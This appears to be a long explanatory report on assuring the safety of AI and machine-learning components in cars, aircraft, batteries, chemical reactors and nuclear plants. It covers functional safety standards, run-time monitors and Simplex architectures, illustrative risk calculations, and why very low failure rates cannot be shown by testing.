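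A worn relay is only a partial comparison, because the network's failure rate depends heavily on the conditions in which people use it. Suppose it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night (the figures are illustrative). If 10% of encounters happen at night, it misses about one in 900 overall. If half of them do, it misses about one in 200, although the network has not changed. Any failure rate therefore applies only to a stated operating domain and mixture of conditions.

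The established techniques for random failure trace how the failure of one part leads to the failure of the system, but Adelard also points out that engineers do not yet understand the failures of AI components well enough to build such models. They may also fail to notice an error when it happens. Treating the failures as random gives engineers a suitable kind of number to aim for, but they still have to work out the number and the consequences of each failure.

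### Classes of technology and levels of use

Most functional safety standards don't mention AI, and some forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists AI as a technique for correcting faults while a system runs, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. According to TR 5469, this entry is under review for future editions.

TR 5469 also assesses whether each technique in IEC 61508's software tables suits AI. Many carry over, including failure analysis, performance testing and software version control. Rules about programming languages and coding style apply to the software libraries that run a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. Mathematical proof can cover parts of an AI system but hardly the whole.

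The report uses this distinction to sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely with existing standards. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. They know of no adequate methods for Class III. A single component can contain elements from different classes. The libraries under a neural network may be in Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

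A separate scale describes what the AI does. The examples in this table apply it to the chemical reactor.

| Level of use | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making its decisions | A network reports that a thermometer may be failing |
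| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes the program for the trip |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot | An AI tool writes a program that displays the trip's status |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network runs the normal temperature control and changes how often the trip has to act |
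| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network on an isolated computer forecasts sales |

At level D, engineers can use existing risk reduction methods for any class of technology, because separation protects the safety function. At all other levels, Class II technology needs the additional methods, and TR 5469 offers no route to approval for Class III. It also restricts AI at levels A1 to C to learning during development, while a component at level D may continue to learn in service.

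Whether a neural network belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether engineers can find adequate methods for the application, which is usually the point in dispute. A company therefore cannot look up the network's class, although the classification helps engineers to organise the argument.

Many of the additional methods for Class II concern data. Developers start from the hazard analysis and check the test data against each hazard. For the hazard of hitting a wheelchair user, they check that the test set contains pictures of wheelchair users and that these cover reasonable variations, such as rain, dusk and a user partly hidden by a parked car. They need enough pictures, with enough variety, to support the risk reduction they intend to claim. The results should also remain stable when a picture changes in ways a person would consider irrelevant.

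This restores part of the lost traceability. Each hazard can now be traced to a set of pictures and a test result, though still not to any identifiable part of the network. TR 5469 acknowledges that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the existing functional safety standards and Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

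European railway standards are changing more cautiously. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the software standard EN 50716, went out for comment in the same month. It would recognise the potential of AI in areas not critical to safety and clarify the rules for AI in support tools.

### Three standards for one car

Carmakers already had two safety standards before ISO/PAS 8800. One of them, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, in which hardware breaks or software departs from its specification. It rates each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can keep control. The hazard then gets an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. ISO 26262 takes the specification as given. As Werling and colleagues explain, if the specification does not mention potholes,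 a car that drives into one at full speed has not malfunctioned.

ISO 21448 covers cases in which everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as when a camera cannot see an obstacle in certain light. This is closer to the way a neural network fails, but neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026).

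*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Qualcomm engineers Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, shows how the gap between these standards could matter, using the example of a car that offers hands-off driving on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway, and the driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving. ISO 26262 gives the function a QM rating because the driver remains responsible for the car, while ISO 21448 requires further analysis because the scenario could cause severe injury and the driver may not regain control. A company that stopped at the QM rating would probably not examine the perception software closely.

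ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for the AI system and the trained model inside it. It covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, with a focus on machine learning (ISO, 2024). ISO 26262 still applies to the vehicle function as a whole, its conventional parts, and processing steps that use no AI.

Engineers first allocate safety requirements to the AI system. They then derive requirements for the dataset from these and link the two so that a reviewer can trace either one to the other. They test the trained model alone and as part of the vehicle. After release, the company has to monitor the AI system and obtain new approval for any modified version. If the system cannot meet a requirement, engineers return to the vehicle's design. They might restrict the conditions in which the function operates or add a different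 kind of sensor.

Pavlitska and colleagues compare nine standards, reports and laws, and judge ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. They conclude that the nine do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO has registered projects for a full ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to cover definitions, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* general requirements, and later parts particular AI methods.

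### Estimating the charge of a car battery

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to the software that estimates how much charge remains in a battery. Conventional software adds up the current flowing in and out, measures the voltage at rest and uses a physical model of the battery. A neural network can instead learn from data how measurements relate to charge. If the software underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway.

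The researchers first divided the estimator between the two standards by placing a simple non-AI monitor beside the network. The monitor, which comes under ISO 26262, checks voltage and temperature and blocks estimates that could lead to thermal runaway. The network comes under ISO/PAS 8800. It is free from safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure, so the researchers next looked for failures in which it couldn't.

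Skoglund and colleagues treated the estimator as a sensor and took the typical sensor failures from ISO 26262. A reading can go out of range, be wrong by a constant amount, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. They assigned the countermeasures to either the monitor or the network. The network's side of the design had to notice abnormal behaviour during operation, compare outputs with expected values on test patterns, and handle invalid sensor readings. The developers would also have to show that the training data were representative and check in service that they remained so. Skoglund and colleagues gave priority to failures that could make the estimate too low, because the worst outcome was a battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment.

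They then tested how an existing network responded to corrupted inputs. The network estimates charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, and its training data covered only six discharge cycles. The computer stores each reading as 64 binary digits, or bits. The researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge, covering 62 of the 64 bits in each input, and compared the estimates with those from uncorrupted data.

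Some of these single-bit faults changed the estimates greatly. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. The size of the input error did not reliably predict its effect. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most but disturbed the estimates least. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. One of the voltage faults mattered only when the charge was below about 44%, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

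Simple checks would catch some of these faults. The network receives readings scaled between 0 and 1. In the number format used, forcing the twelfth bit to 1 turns a reading of 0.8 into 1.6, which is out of range. Forcing the eleventh bit to 0 turns the same reading into 0.2, which could be genuine. Detecting that fault would require comparing the reading with earlier ones or with those from another sensor.

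The study is more convincing as a demonstration of how to divide the work than as a test of the estimator. The researchers were most concerned about estimates that are too low, but their error measures ignore direction, so the results do not separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Their data came from batteries discharging, although overcharging happens during charging. They argue that the results are still relevant because a car may begin charging from an estimate that is already too low. They left the monitor's effectiveness for future work. They also set no limit on how wrong the estimate may be, so no test result could show that the network was good enough.

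### Safety cases for vehicles and aircraft

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case and lists the subjects that the case must address. It places less emphasis on the order of development steps. Pavlitska and colleagues note that the listed subjects include problems specific to neural networks, such as vulnerability to manipulated inputs.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps developers write the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. If verification shows that the model does not meet a requirement, the developers return to an earlier stage, for instance to collect more data.

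The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. Relevant pictures come from the same model of camera that the finished system uses. For accuracy, at least three experts check the labels on images of skin cancer. A balanced weather dataset has roughly equal amounts of data from every month, and a complete dataset for an outdoor security camera includes images from both day and night.

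The original method covers components trained on labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a component learns by trial and error from a reward. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A component like this has no fixed dataset, so the developers write a training plan, and a separate team writes the verification plan. The simulator must meet the same four data criteria, because it supplies the experience the component learns from.

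In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work in 2019 on a process for developing and certifying learned components, to be published as ARP6983 and ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous uses for later. Under EASA's approach, called "learning assurance", developers have to justify their data and training process and show that the model performs adequately on data it was not trained on. This evidence is meant to replace the link between requirements and code that conventional software must have under DO-178C.

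### Where the component's target comes from

The missing error limit in the battery study is part of a wider problem. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. AMLAS similarly takes the safety requirements allocated to the component as correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case.

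For driver assistance, engineers can often derive such a figure. In a lane-keeping system described by Werling and colleagues, a simple limiter prevents steering too violent for any driver to correct, and the driver can deal with gentler mistakes. The company might then accept one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours and demonstrate this rate on the road. BMW's system, by contrast, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away, so the driver cannot be expected to catch its mistakes. Much more of the responsibility therefore falls on perception. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends deriving component targets from the vehicle's risk but is vague about how to do it.

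One reply is that a component standard should not set the target. The reactor trip's target, for example, came from the needs of the plant and would be the same for a trained component. This reply works well where engineers can isolate the component's share of the risk, as they can for the trip. It helps less with a car's perception system, whose errors have very different consequences from one moment to the next.

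Abbaspour and colleagues reply more directly by deriving requirements for the software that decides whether the car is on a motorway. For example, at least 99% of its classifications must be correct, and it must make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The company would test the software in many scenarios, estimate the remaining risk, and compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk was too high, engineers would tighten the requirements and test again.

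Much of the derivation is still missing. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km. To meet the target, no more than one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to an undesired event, and Abbaspour and colleagues do not derive that proportion. The two accuracy requirements also differ greatly. The software has to update its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If it classifies the road just as often, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, whereas the other requirement allows one. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept, and it does show the form that a derivation could take, but a real safety case would need to justify each number.

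Werling and colleagues build on ISO/PAS 8800, filling the gap with statistical models and simulations of the whole vehicle. Their objection is therefore a reason to extend the new standards rather than abandon them.

### Whether a good process shows that the product is safe

Even if the target is sound, a company could follow every step of a standard and still produce a component that misses the target. Conventional software has the same problem, but Adelard explains why it is worse for AI. Each stage of conventional development is supposed to prevent faults or find those introduced earlier. Developers of most machine learning models cannot do this reliably, because they cannot trace their intentions into the model's behaviour. Complying with a standard may therefore bring limited benefit, even if the standard describes the best available practice.

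Conventional standards also have a long record, most clearly in aviation, while learned components have no comparable record in highly critical functions. Adelard adds that AI development is still experimental, so any account of good practice may soon be out of date. ISO addresses this by keeping the general requirements in Part 2 of its new series independent of any particular technology and leaving specific methods to later parts. This should make the series easier to update, but the general requirements, which will last longest, will also be the least specific.

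Supporters of the new standards can reply that these documents call for evidence about the product as well as the process. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 tests the model against measurable requirements and monitors it in service. AMLAS also includes verification. TR 5469 accepts that testing will be incomplete and uses scrutiny of the development process to reduce the remaining risk.

The process requirements also help engineers judge whether a test result is meaningful. If a network detects 99.9% of pedestrians in a test, the result is worthless if the developers trained it on the same pictures, and misleading if the test contained no wheelchair users. Engineers need records of where the data came from, who labelled it and how the developers kept the test set separate to know what the 99.9% refers to, although these records cannot show that the network is safe. Standards for learned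 components are therefore worth having even if compliance alone never justifies a SIL.

The case for separate standards is weaker if the aim is to rely on a learned component alone for a high level of safety. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software, because its expected behaviour is hard to define and testing has limits. Adelard would still allow AI where the benefits outweigh the added risk and the total risk remains tolerable. It advises companies to analyse the whole system first, including the operators and any monitors around the AI, and then the AI component.

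## The view that safety must rest on simpler parts around the AI

Adelard's advice to analyse the whole system first leaves open how much of the safety case should depend on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue for as little as possible. They think engineers have drifted from the "safe use of AI" towards trying to build "safe AI". They want engineers to return to safe use by treating a learned component as an untrusted black box and getting safety from the parts around it, which engineers can understand.

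Nobody can test an airliner's software for a billion hours, so engineers also rely on detailed knowledge of how the program works. They have no such knowledge of a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers cannot assume they have kept faults out of an AI component, and should design the rest of the system to tolerate them. Engineers add a monitor that checks whether the network is behaving acceptably in its current situation, which is easier than proving in advance that it will behave acceptably in every situation.

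Relying on a monitor only helps if it is simpler than the AI, and often it can be. The physics inside a reactor core is complicated, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity are enough to keep the core safe. They compare this to judging an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate. A program that compares a few readings with fixed limits is short, and the existing standards fully apply to it.

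Engineers have long done something similar when putting off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin into critical systems. By contrast, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments mostly reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they liken to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They accept that better training is worthwhile and that designers can choose how much the safety case relies on the AI. But for high-risk uses, they want governments to require or reward external monitoring, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms.

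CNSC, ONR and NRC reach a similar position because nobody can quantify how often an AI component will fail. They say the integrity of the function may therefore have to come from the architecture. They suggest that conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that people can trust the wider system. They add that engineers still need to understand how the AI could fail before relying on other parts to contain it, because its failures may spread in unexpected ways.

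### Three claims a safety case can make

Adelard describes three claims that a safety case can make about a hazard involving AI. The most reassuring is that the system can tolerate anything the AI does, without checking whether the AI is right. To support this claim, engineers must know the full range of outputs and show that all of them are safe. The component's design may limit the range, since a 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values. A conventional program may also cap the output, or a physical stop may prevent a valve from opening too far. The claim suits simple outputs, but it is much harder to make for an AI that plans long sequences of actions, because nobody can list all the possible sequences.

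A safety case can instead claim that the AI could cause harm but other parts will prevent it. Those parts may be automatic, like the reactor trip, or include people. Engineers then have to show that the protection will detect the problem in time and bring the system to a safe state.

The remaining claim is that the AI may cause some harm but removes more risk than it adds, as with the glove box that spares workers a radiation dose. Adelard also suggests using AI as a second check on an operator's decisions, with an alert whenever the two disagree. This could catch mistakes in monotonous work, but operators might come to depend on the alerts and lose their skills. A claim of net benefit requires an estimate of how often the AI fails, and the architectural approach is meant to work without that estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument therefore rests mainly on tolerance and protection.

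The safety of one system can rest on different claims for different hazards. A robot might be unable to hurt anyone because a fence surrounds it, while a separate monitor stops it from damaging the equipment inside the fence.

### A complex controller with a simple one in reserve

The Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, is a common way to provide automatic protection. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, and for updating control software safely while it runs. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a particular block of airspace. Suppose the block is 1 km square and the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second (the figures here are illustrative). The system works in four steps:

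1. A complex controller, in this case a neural network, proposes the next movement. Nobody has verified the network.
2. A monitor takes the aircraft's position from a conventional navigation system and uses a simple model of flight to predict where the aircraft will be at the next check, one second later.
3. If a simple backup controller could still turn the aircraft round from there, the monitor lets the network's command through. Otherwise it switches control to the backup.
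4. The backup, which engineers have verified in advance, carries out the recovery action by turning the aircraft back towards the middle.

The monitor has to switch to the backup well before the aircraft reaches the boundary. If the backup needs 150 m to turn round and the aircraft covers 20 m between checks, the monitor must switch 170 m from the edge. The network can then use a square of 660 m by 660 m, or 44% of the airspace. If the engineers can prove only that the backup needs no more than 300 m, the monitor has to switch at 320 m, and the network can use only 13% of the airspace, even though the backup really needs only 150 m. In general, the complex controller has only as much freedom as the certified recovery region of its backup allows, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) describe in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.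 They try to enlarge that region by switching between several backups according to the circumstances.

The monitor also has to predict the system's behavior accurately enough. The one in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a nominal model, which describes how the system should normally behave. If the aircraft's model leaves out strong gusts, the engineers need a wider margin. They also have to design a new switching rule for each system.

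Some designers use a safety filter instead of a switch, which changes unsafe commands into safe ones and leaves the complex controller in charge. Jäger and colleagues note that the filter requires an optimisation calculation while the system is running and can cause chattering, in which the control signal flips rapidly back and forth. Other designers keep the switch but try to use it less. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant in which the complex controller receives some information from the safe one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

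The backup does not have to do the network's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. The network might be following a power line and looking for damaged insulators, while the backup only has to turn the aircraft round. Engineers can therefore make the backup simple enough to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, already endorses putting conventional run-time checks around such components.

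### What a monitor can watch

The aircraft's monitor checks where a command would take the aircraft. Adelard divides monitors into those that watch the AI's environment, those that watch its internal state and those that watch its behaviour. Each kind has a known weakness.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operating domain. This is easy if the domain is a range of water temperatures, but much harder if it is "daylight with good visibility", because a program cannot readily tell whether an image meets that description. The training data may also cover some parts of the domain thinly. A detector for unfamiliar inputs must learn from the same data, so it is as hard to assure as the AI itself, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors. Changing the environment is sometimes easier. A company could install extra lamps and a light meter so that the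 camera always has enough light.

A health monitor checks the AI for internal signs of failure, usually through some measure of its confidence. The measure nearly always comes from the AI or depends on its outputs, so a faulty model can produce a faulty measure. Adelard warns engineers not to treat this measure as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. A network that reports 99% confidence in its answers may be wrong far more than 1% of the time.

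A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs against rules written by engineers. It can be separate from the AI and much simpler, but it catches only the failures the rules cover. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested one on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object the network had classified as a pedestrian within 30 m to remain detected, with confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

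The network failed without any sign of it in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, glare from the low sun hit the camera and a pedestrian vanished from the network's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised the alarm because someone so close could not have disappeared. In the two scenarios it missed, the network classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, which the monitor's rule did not cover.

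Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The simulator knows which objects are real pedestrians, but a monitor on the road would have to work that out, which is the network's job. A layer that misses 2 failures out of 31 catches about 94% of them but reduces risk by a factor of only about 15, near the bottom of the SIL 1 band. Yang and Wang also counted the network's failures using the same rule that the monitor enforces, which favours the monitor.

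False alarms also matter, because each one could make the car brake for no reason. The monitor raised none in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that this result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about one false alarm in every 28 ordinary scenarios, which would be intolerable on the road. A much longer test could show whether the true rate is low enough.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) accounts for failures that monitors miss by grading AI uses by how easily their failures can be detected. If a failure would significantly affect a safety function, Adelard rates the risk as medium when conventional monitors or people would easily notice it, and high when the output would be wrong but plausible.

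Monitors can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a rule that a self-driving car should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Breaking the rule does not hurt anyone, but frequent breaches can reveal a problem. If they come from one car, they suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, and if they occur across the fleet, they suggest a flaw in the design or the safety case.

When engineers set a monitor's limits, they have to consider both the safe region, where the system cannot cause harm, and the effective region, where the supplier's tests show that the AI does its job well. The aircraft could be safe but useless if it circled in the middle of its airspace, or it could inspect a power line well but be just outside the safe boundary. Adelard recommends keeping normal operation inside both regions. The edge of the effective region is harder to find because a network's performance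 is so irregular. Narrow limits make monitoring easier but remove some of the reason for using AI.

### An AI that controls a cooling valve

The chemical reactor shows how these parts work together (the figures are again illustrative). The owner leaves the 170 °C trip as it was and lets a neural network set the cooling-water valve during normal operation, hoping for a steadier temperature and a better product. With the valve 50% open, the vessel settles at 150 °C. Each additional percentage point of opening lowers that temperature by 1.5 °C.

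A short conventional program, the limiter, sits between the network and the valve and keeps the valve between 40% and 60% open, whatever the network outputs. At 40% the vessel settles at 165 °C, which is below the trip's limit, and at 60% it settles at 135 °C. The upper limit is necessary because too much cooling slows the reaction, which lets unreacted feed build up in the vessel, and all of it may later react at once.

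The limiter has to restrict the valve's rate of change as well as its range, because a sudden move between two permitted settings can be dangerous. If the network held the valve at 60% for an hour and then moved it straight to 40%, the accumulated feed would start to react just as the cooling fell, and the temperature could rise well above 165 °C. The limiter therefore allows a change of only one percentage point per minute, so the same move takes 20 minutes and the feed has time to react gradually. The engineers have to show that every permitted sequence of settings is safe, as well as every individual setting.

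These limits depend on the cooling water being cold and at full pressure. If the water warms up, a 40% opening may no longer keep the vessel below 170 °C. The limiter therefore also measures the water, and if it is outside the stated range, the limiter switches control of the valve from the network to the plant's old temperature controller, as in Simplex. If the vessel reaches 170 °C anyway, the trip shuts off the feed using its own sensor, computer and valve. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system keeps the running plant within safe limits and a separate shutdown system stops the plant if the limitation system fails.

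The original team estimated that the vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection. Suppose faults in the old controller caused half of these dangerous events and other problems, such as a loss of cooling water, caused the other half, or one event in 20 years each. The old controller is now seldom in charge because the network has taken over. To keep the total the same, the network and the limiter together may cause no more than one dangerous event in 20 years.

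The team claims no reliability for the network and assumes that it always outputs the worst possible setting, so the calculation does not use a failure rate for it. A dangerous event then occurs whenever the limiter fails to restrain the network. The limiter may therefore fail dangerously at most once in 20 years (175,200 hours). This rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in SIL 1, the least demanding level. Dangerous events from all causes still occur once in 10 years. The trip reduces the risk of a burst by a factor of 200 and the relief valve by a factor of 10, so the vessel still bursts once in 20,000 years.

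Without the limiter, the team could not do this, because if the network caused one dangerous event a month, the same arithmetic would give a burst about once in 170 years, more than 100 times too often. The multiplication also assumes that the limiter, the trip and the relief valve fail independently, which the team would have to justify separately.

### Showing that the AI is worth having

If the owner replaced the network with a random number generator, the valve would wander between 40% and 60% and spoil the product, but the vessel would burst no more often. Adelard uses this comparison to show that safe limits on an AI's outputs can make the risk tolerable but cannot justify using the AI. To justify it, ALARP requires the owner to show that the network is preferable to the alternatives, and the old controller is a strong alternative. Adelard thinks AI may be hard to justify where a conventional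 system already does the job adequately and reliably, and that the owner is unlikely to succeed if the AI is only slightly better on some inputs and introduces significant new hazards.

This objection leaves the safety argument intact, but the owner has to make a second argument with different evidence. The owner needs safety integrity levels (SILs) and independent layers to show that the vessel will burst no more than once in 20,000 years, whereas a few weeks of comparison might be enough to show that the network holds the temperature steadier than the old controller. If that second conclusion turned out to be wrong, the owner would lose some product. Adelard considers optimisation within a safe range particularly well suited to AI for this reason.

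The two arguments are harder to separate when the benefit is safety. If the owner justifies the network by saying it will cause fewer demands on the trip than the old controller did, the safety case has to include evidence of how well the network performs.

### When nothing else can do the AI's job

The reactor also had a conventional controller that could take over, which most uses of AI lack. Adelard expects that recovery without one will usually mean handing control to a person.

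Handing control to a person provides limited protection. On HSE's figures for operators, a monitor that does this usually reduces risk by a factor of about 10, and by 100 at best, even if the monitor never fails. The person also needs time to understand what has happened, and someone supervising a self-driving car may have only a second or two.

Stopping is the usual alternative, and Yang and Wang call it the highest level of safety. It works for the reactor, with some loss of production. But a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Yang and Wang also describe reducing performance, so that a car slows down, leaves a larger gap and alerts the driver. The system still needs a controller that can drive the car slowly and safely.

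Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking the AI's output before anyone uses it. An AI might propose hundreds of designs for a component, and a conventional program could calculate the stresses in each. As Adelard points out, the AI could be wrong most of the time and still be useful, because the company needs only one good design. Similarly, a simulation could check a robot's planned movements before the robot makes them. Engineers need enough time to run these checks, and a conventional program that can recognise a bad answer even though it could not have produced a good one.

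Companies can also give the system a simpler task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track instead of sharing the road with cars and pedestrians. The bus would be less useful but would no longer need sophisticated AI to recognise other road users. CNSC, ONR and NRC accept that in some uses no conventional technology can intervene effectively. They hope that engineers will eventually find ways to verify AI for such uses, and expect a clear demonstration of those methods before anyone deploys the AI.

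### When the monitor needs AI as well

The unmanned aircraft's monitor needed only the aircraft's position, which a conventional navigation system could supply. A self-driving car's monitor has to locate pedestrians, which conventional software does not do well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems whose monitors contain no AI from those whose monitors depend on AI for perception. Engineers can make very strong claims only about the first kind.

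If a car's monitor takes its list of objects from the main system, it will miss any pedestrian that the main system misses. It may also fail to predict a collision with a pedestrian that the main system does detect. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor using the same information would have been no better able to predict the collision.

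The alternative is a monitor with simple sensors and no AI, such as a forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes. Engineers can assure a device like this, but it protects against only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing emergency brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions. Simple monitors can also intervene too often. For example, the main system might correctly recognise a cardboard box ahead and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system detects an obstruction and slams on the brakes.

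Bloomfield and Rushby propose borrowing the nuclear ladder. Between the main system and the emergency brake, they would add a second AI system concerned only with safety. It could treat the box simply as an unidentified obstacle and change lanes early, so the emergency brake would rarely be needed. They would also use several emergency systems for different conditions, such as radar with braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed reduction for open roads.

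The middle layer needs only modest assurance as long as the emergency system can deal with whatever that layer misses, since a failure would usually cause just an uncomfortable stop. Where the emergency system gives no protection, as in the sideways collisions at junctions, only the AI layers can prevent a crash, so the safety case has to include a claim about how often they fail.

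## Whether the failure rate of an AI component can be measured

CNSC, ONR and NRC said in 2024 that there is no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that this makes it hard to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity". This is a serious problem for a standard such as IEC 61508, whose safety integrity levels (SILs) are numerical targets. If engineers cannot give the network in the reactor trip a failure rate, they cannot show that the trip fails at most once in 200 demands, however reliable the relay and the valve are.

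Most conventional software has no measured failure rate either. Engineers can rely instead on the long record of the methods that standards prescribe, but learned components have no such record. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers also need reliability figures for software to show that they have reduced a system's risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). He finds that producing such figures is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case, so he doubts that standards will ever require them. A company that only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

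Taken literally, the regulators' statement is too strong. The target for the weld radiographs in ONR's own sandbox, 90% detection with 95% confidence, is a failure probability that engineers can test. The difficulty is how small a failure probability they can demonstrate and how long the result stays true.

### How many tests a target requires

The chance of surviving *n* independent demands, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−*pn*) when the failure probability *p* is small. A run of successes might mean that the component is good, or that the testers were lucky. To keep the chance of such luck below α, they need e^(−*pn*) to be no more than α, which gives *n* = ln(1/α)/*p*. For a component in continuous use, *p* is a rate per hour and the number of tests becomes a time:

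T = ln(1/α)/*p*

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so engineers need failure-free experience about three times as long as the interval they want to claim between failures.

| Target | Failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| One missed defect in 10 (the weld radiographs) | About 30 defects |
| One failure in 200 demands (the reactor trip) | About 600 demands |
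| One failure in 10,000 demands (the best claim ONR accepts for one computer-based system) | About 30,000 demands |
| One failure in a billion hours (an airliner) | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

Two 1993 papers established that the airliner's target cannot be verified for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) showed that someone who has seen a program run for some time without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only an even chance that it will run as long again without failing. The 115,000 years that Bloomfield and Rushby give for the airliner is about a billion hours, so running that long without failure would give only even odds of another billion hours without failure.

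*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps if a program receives few inputs, because the test can skip the idle time between them. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it would need only 1.3 years of testing. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip.

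Testers find the frequent faults first and then wait longer and longer for the rest, so finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini report that testers of one command and control system had run it for 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and for 70 times by the 130th. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

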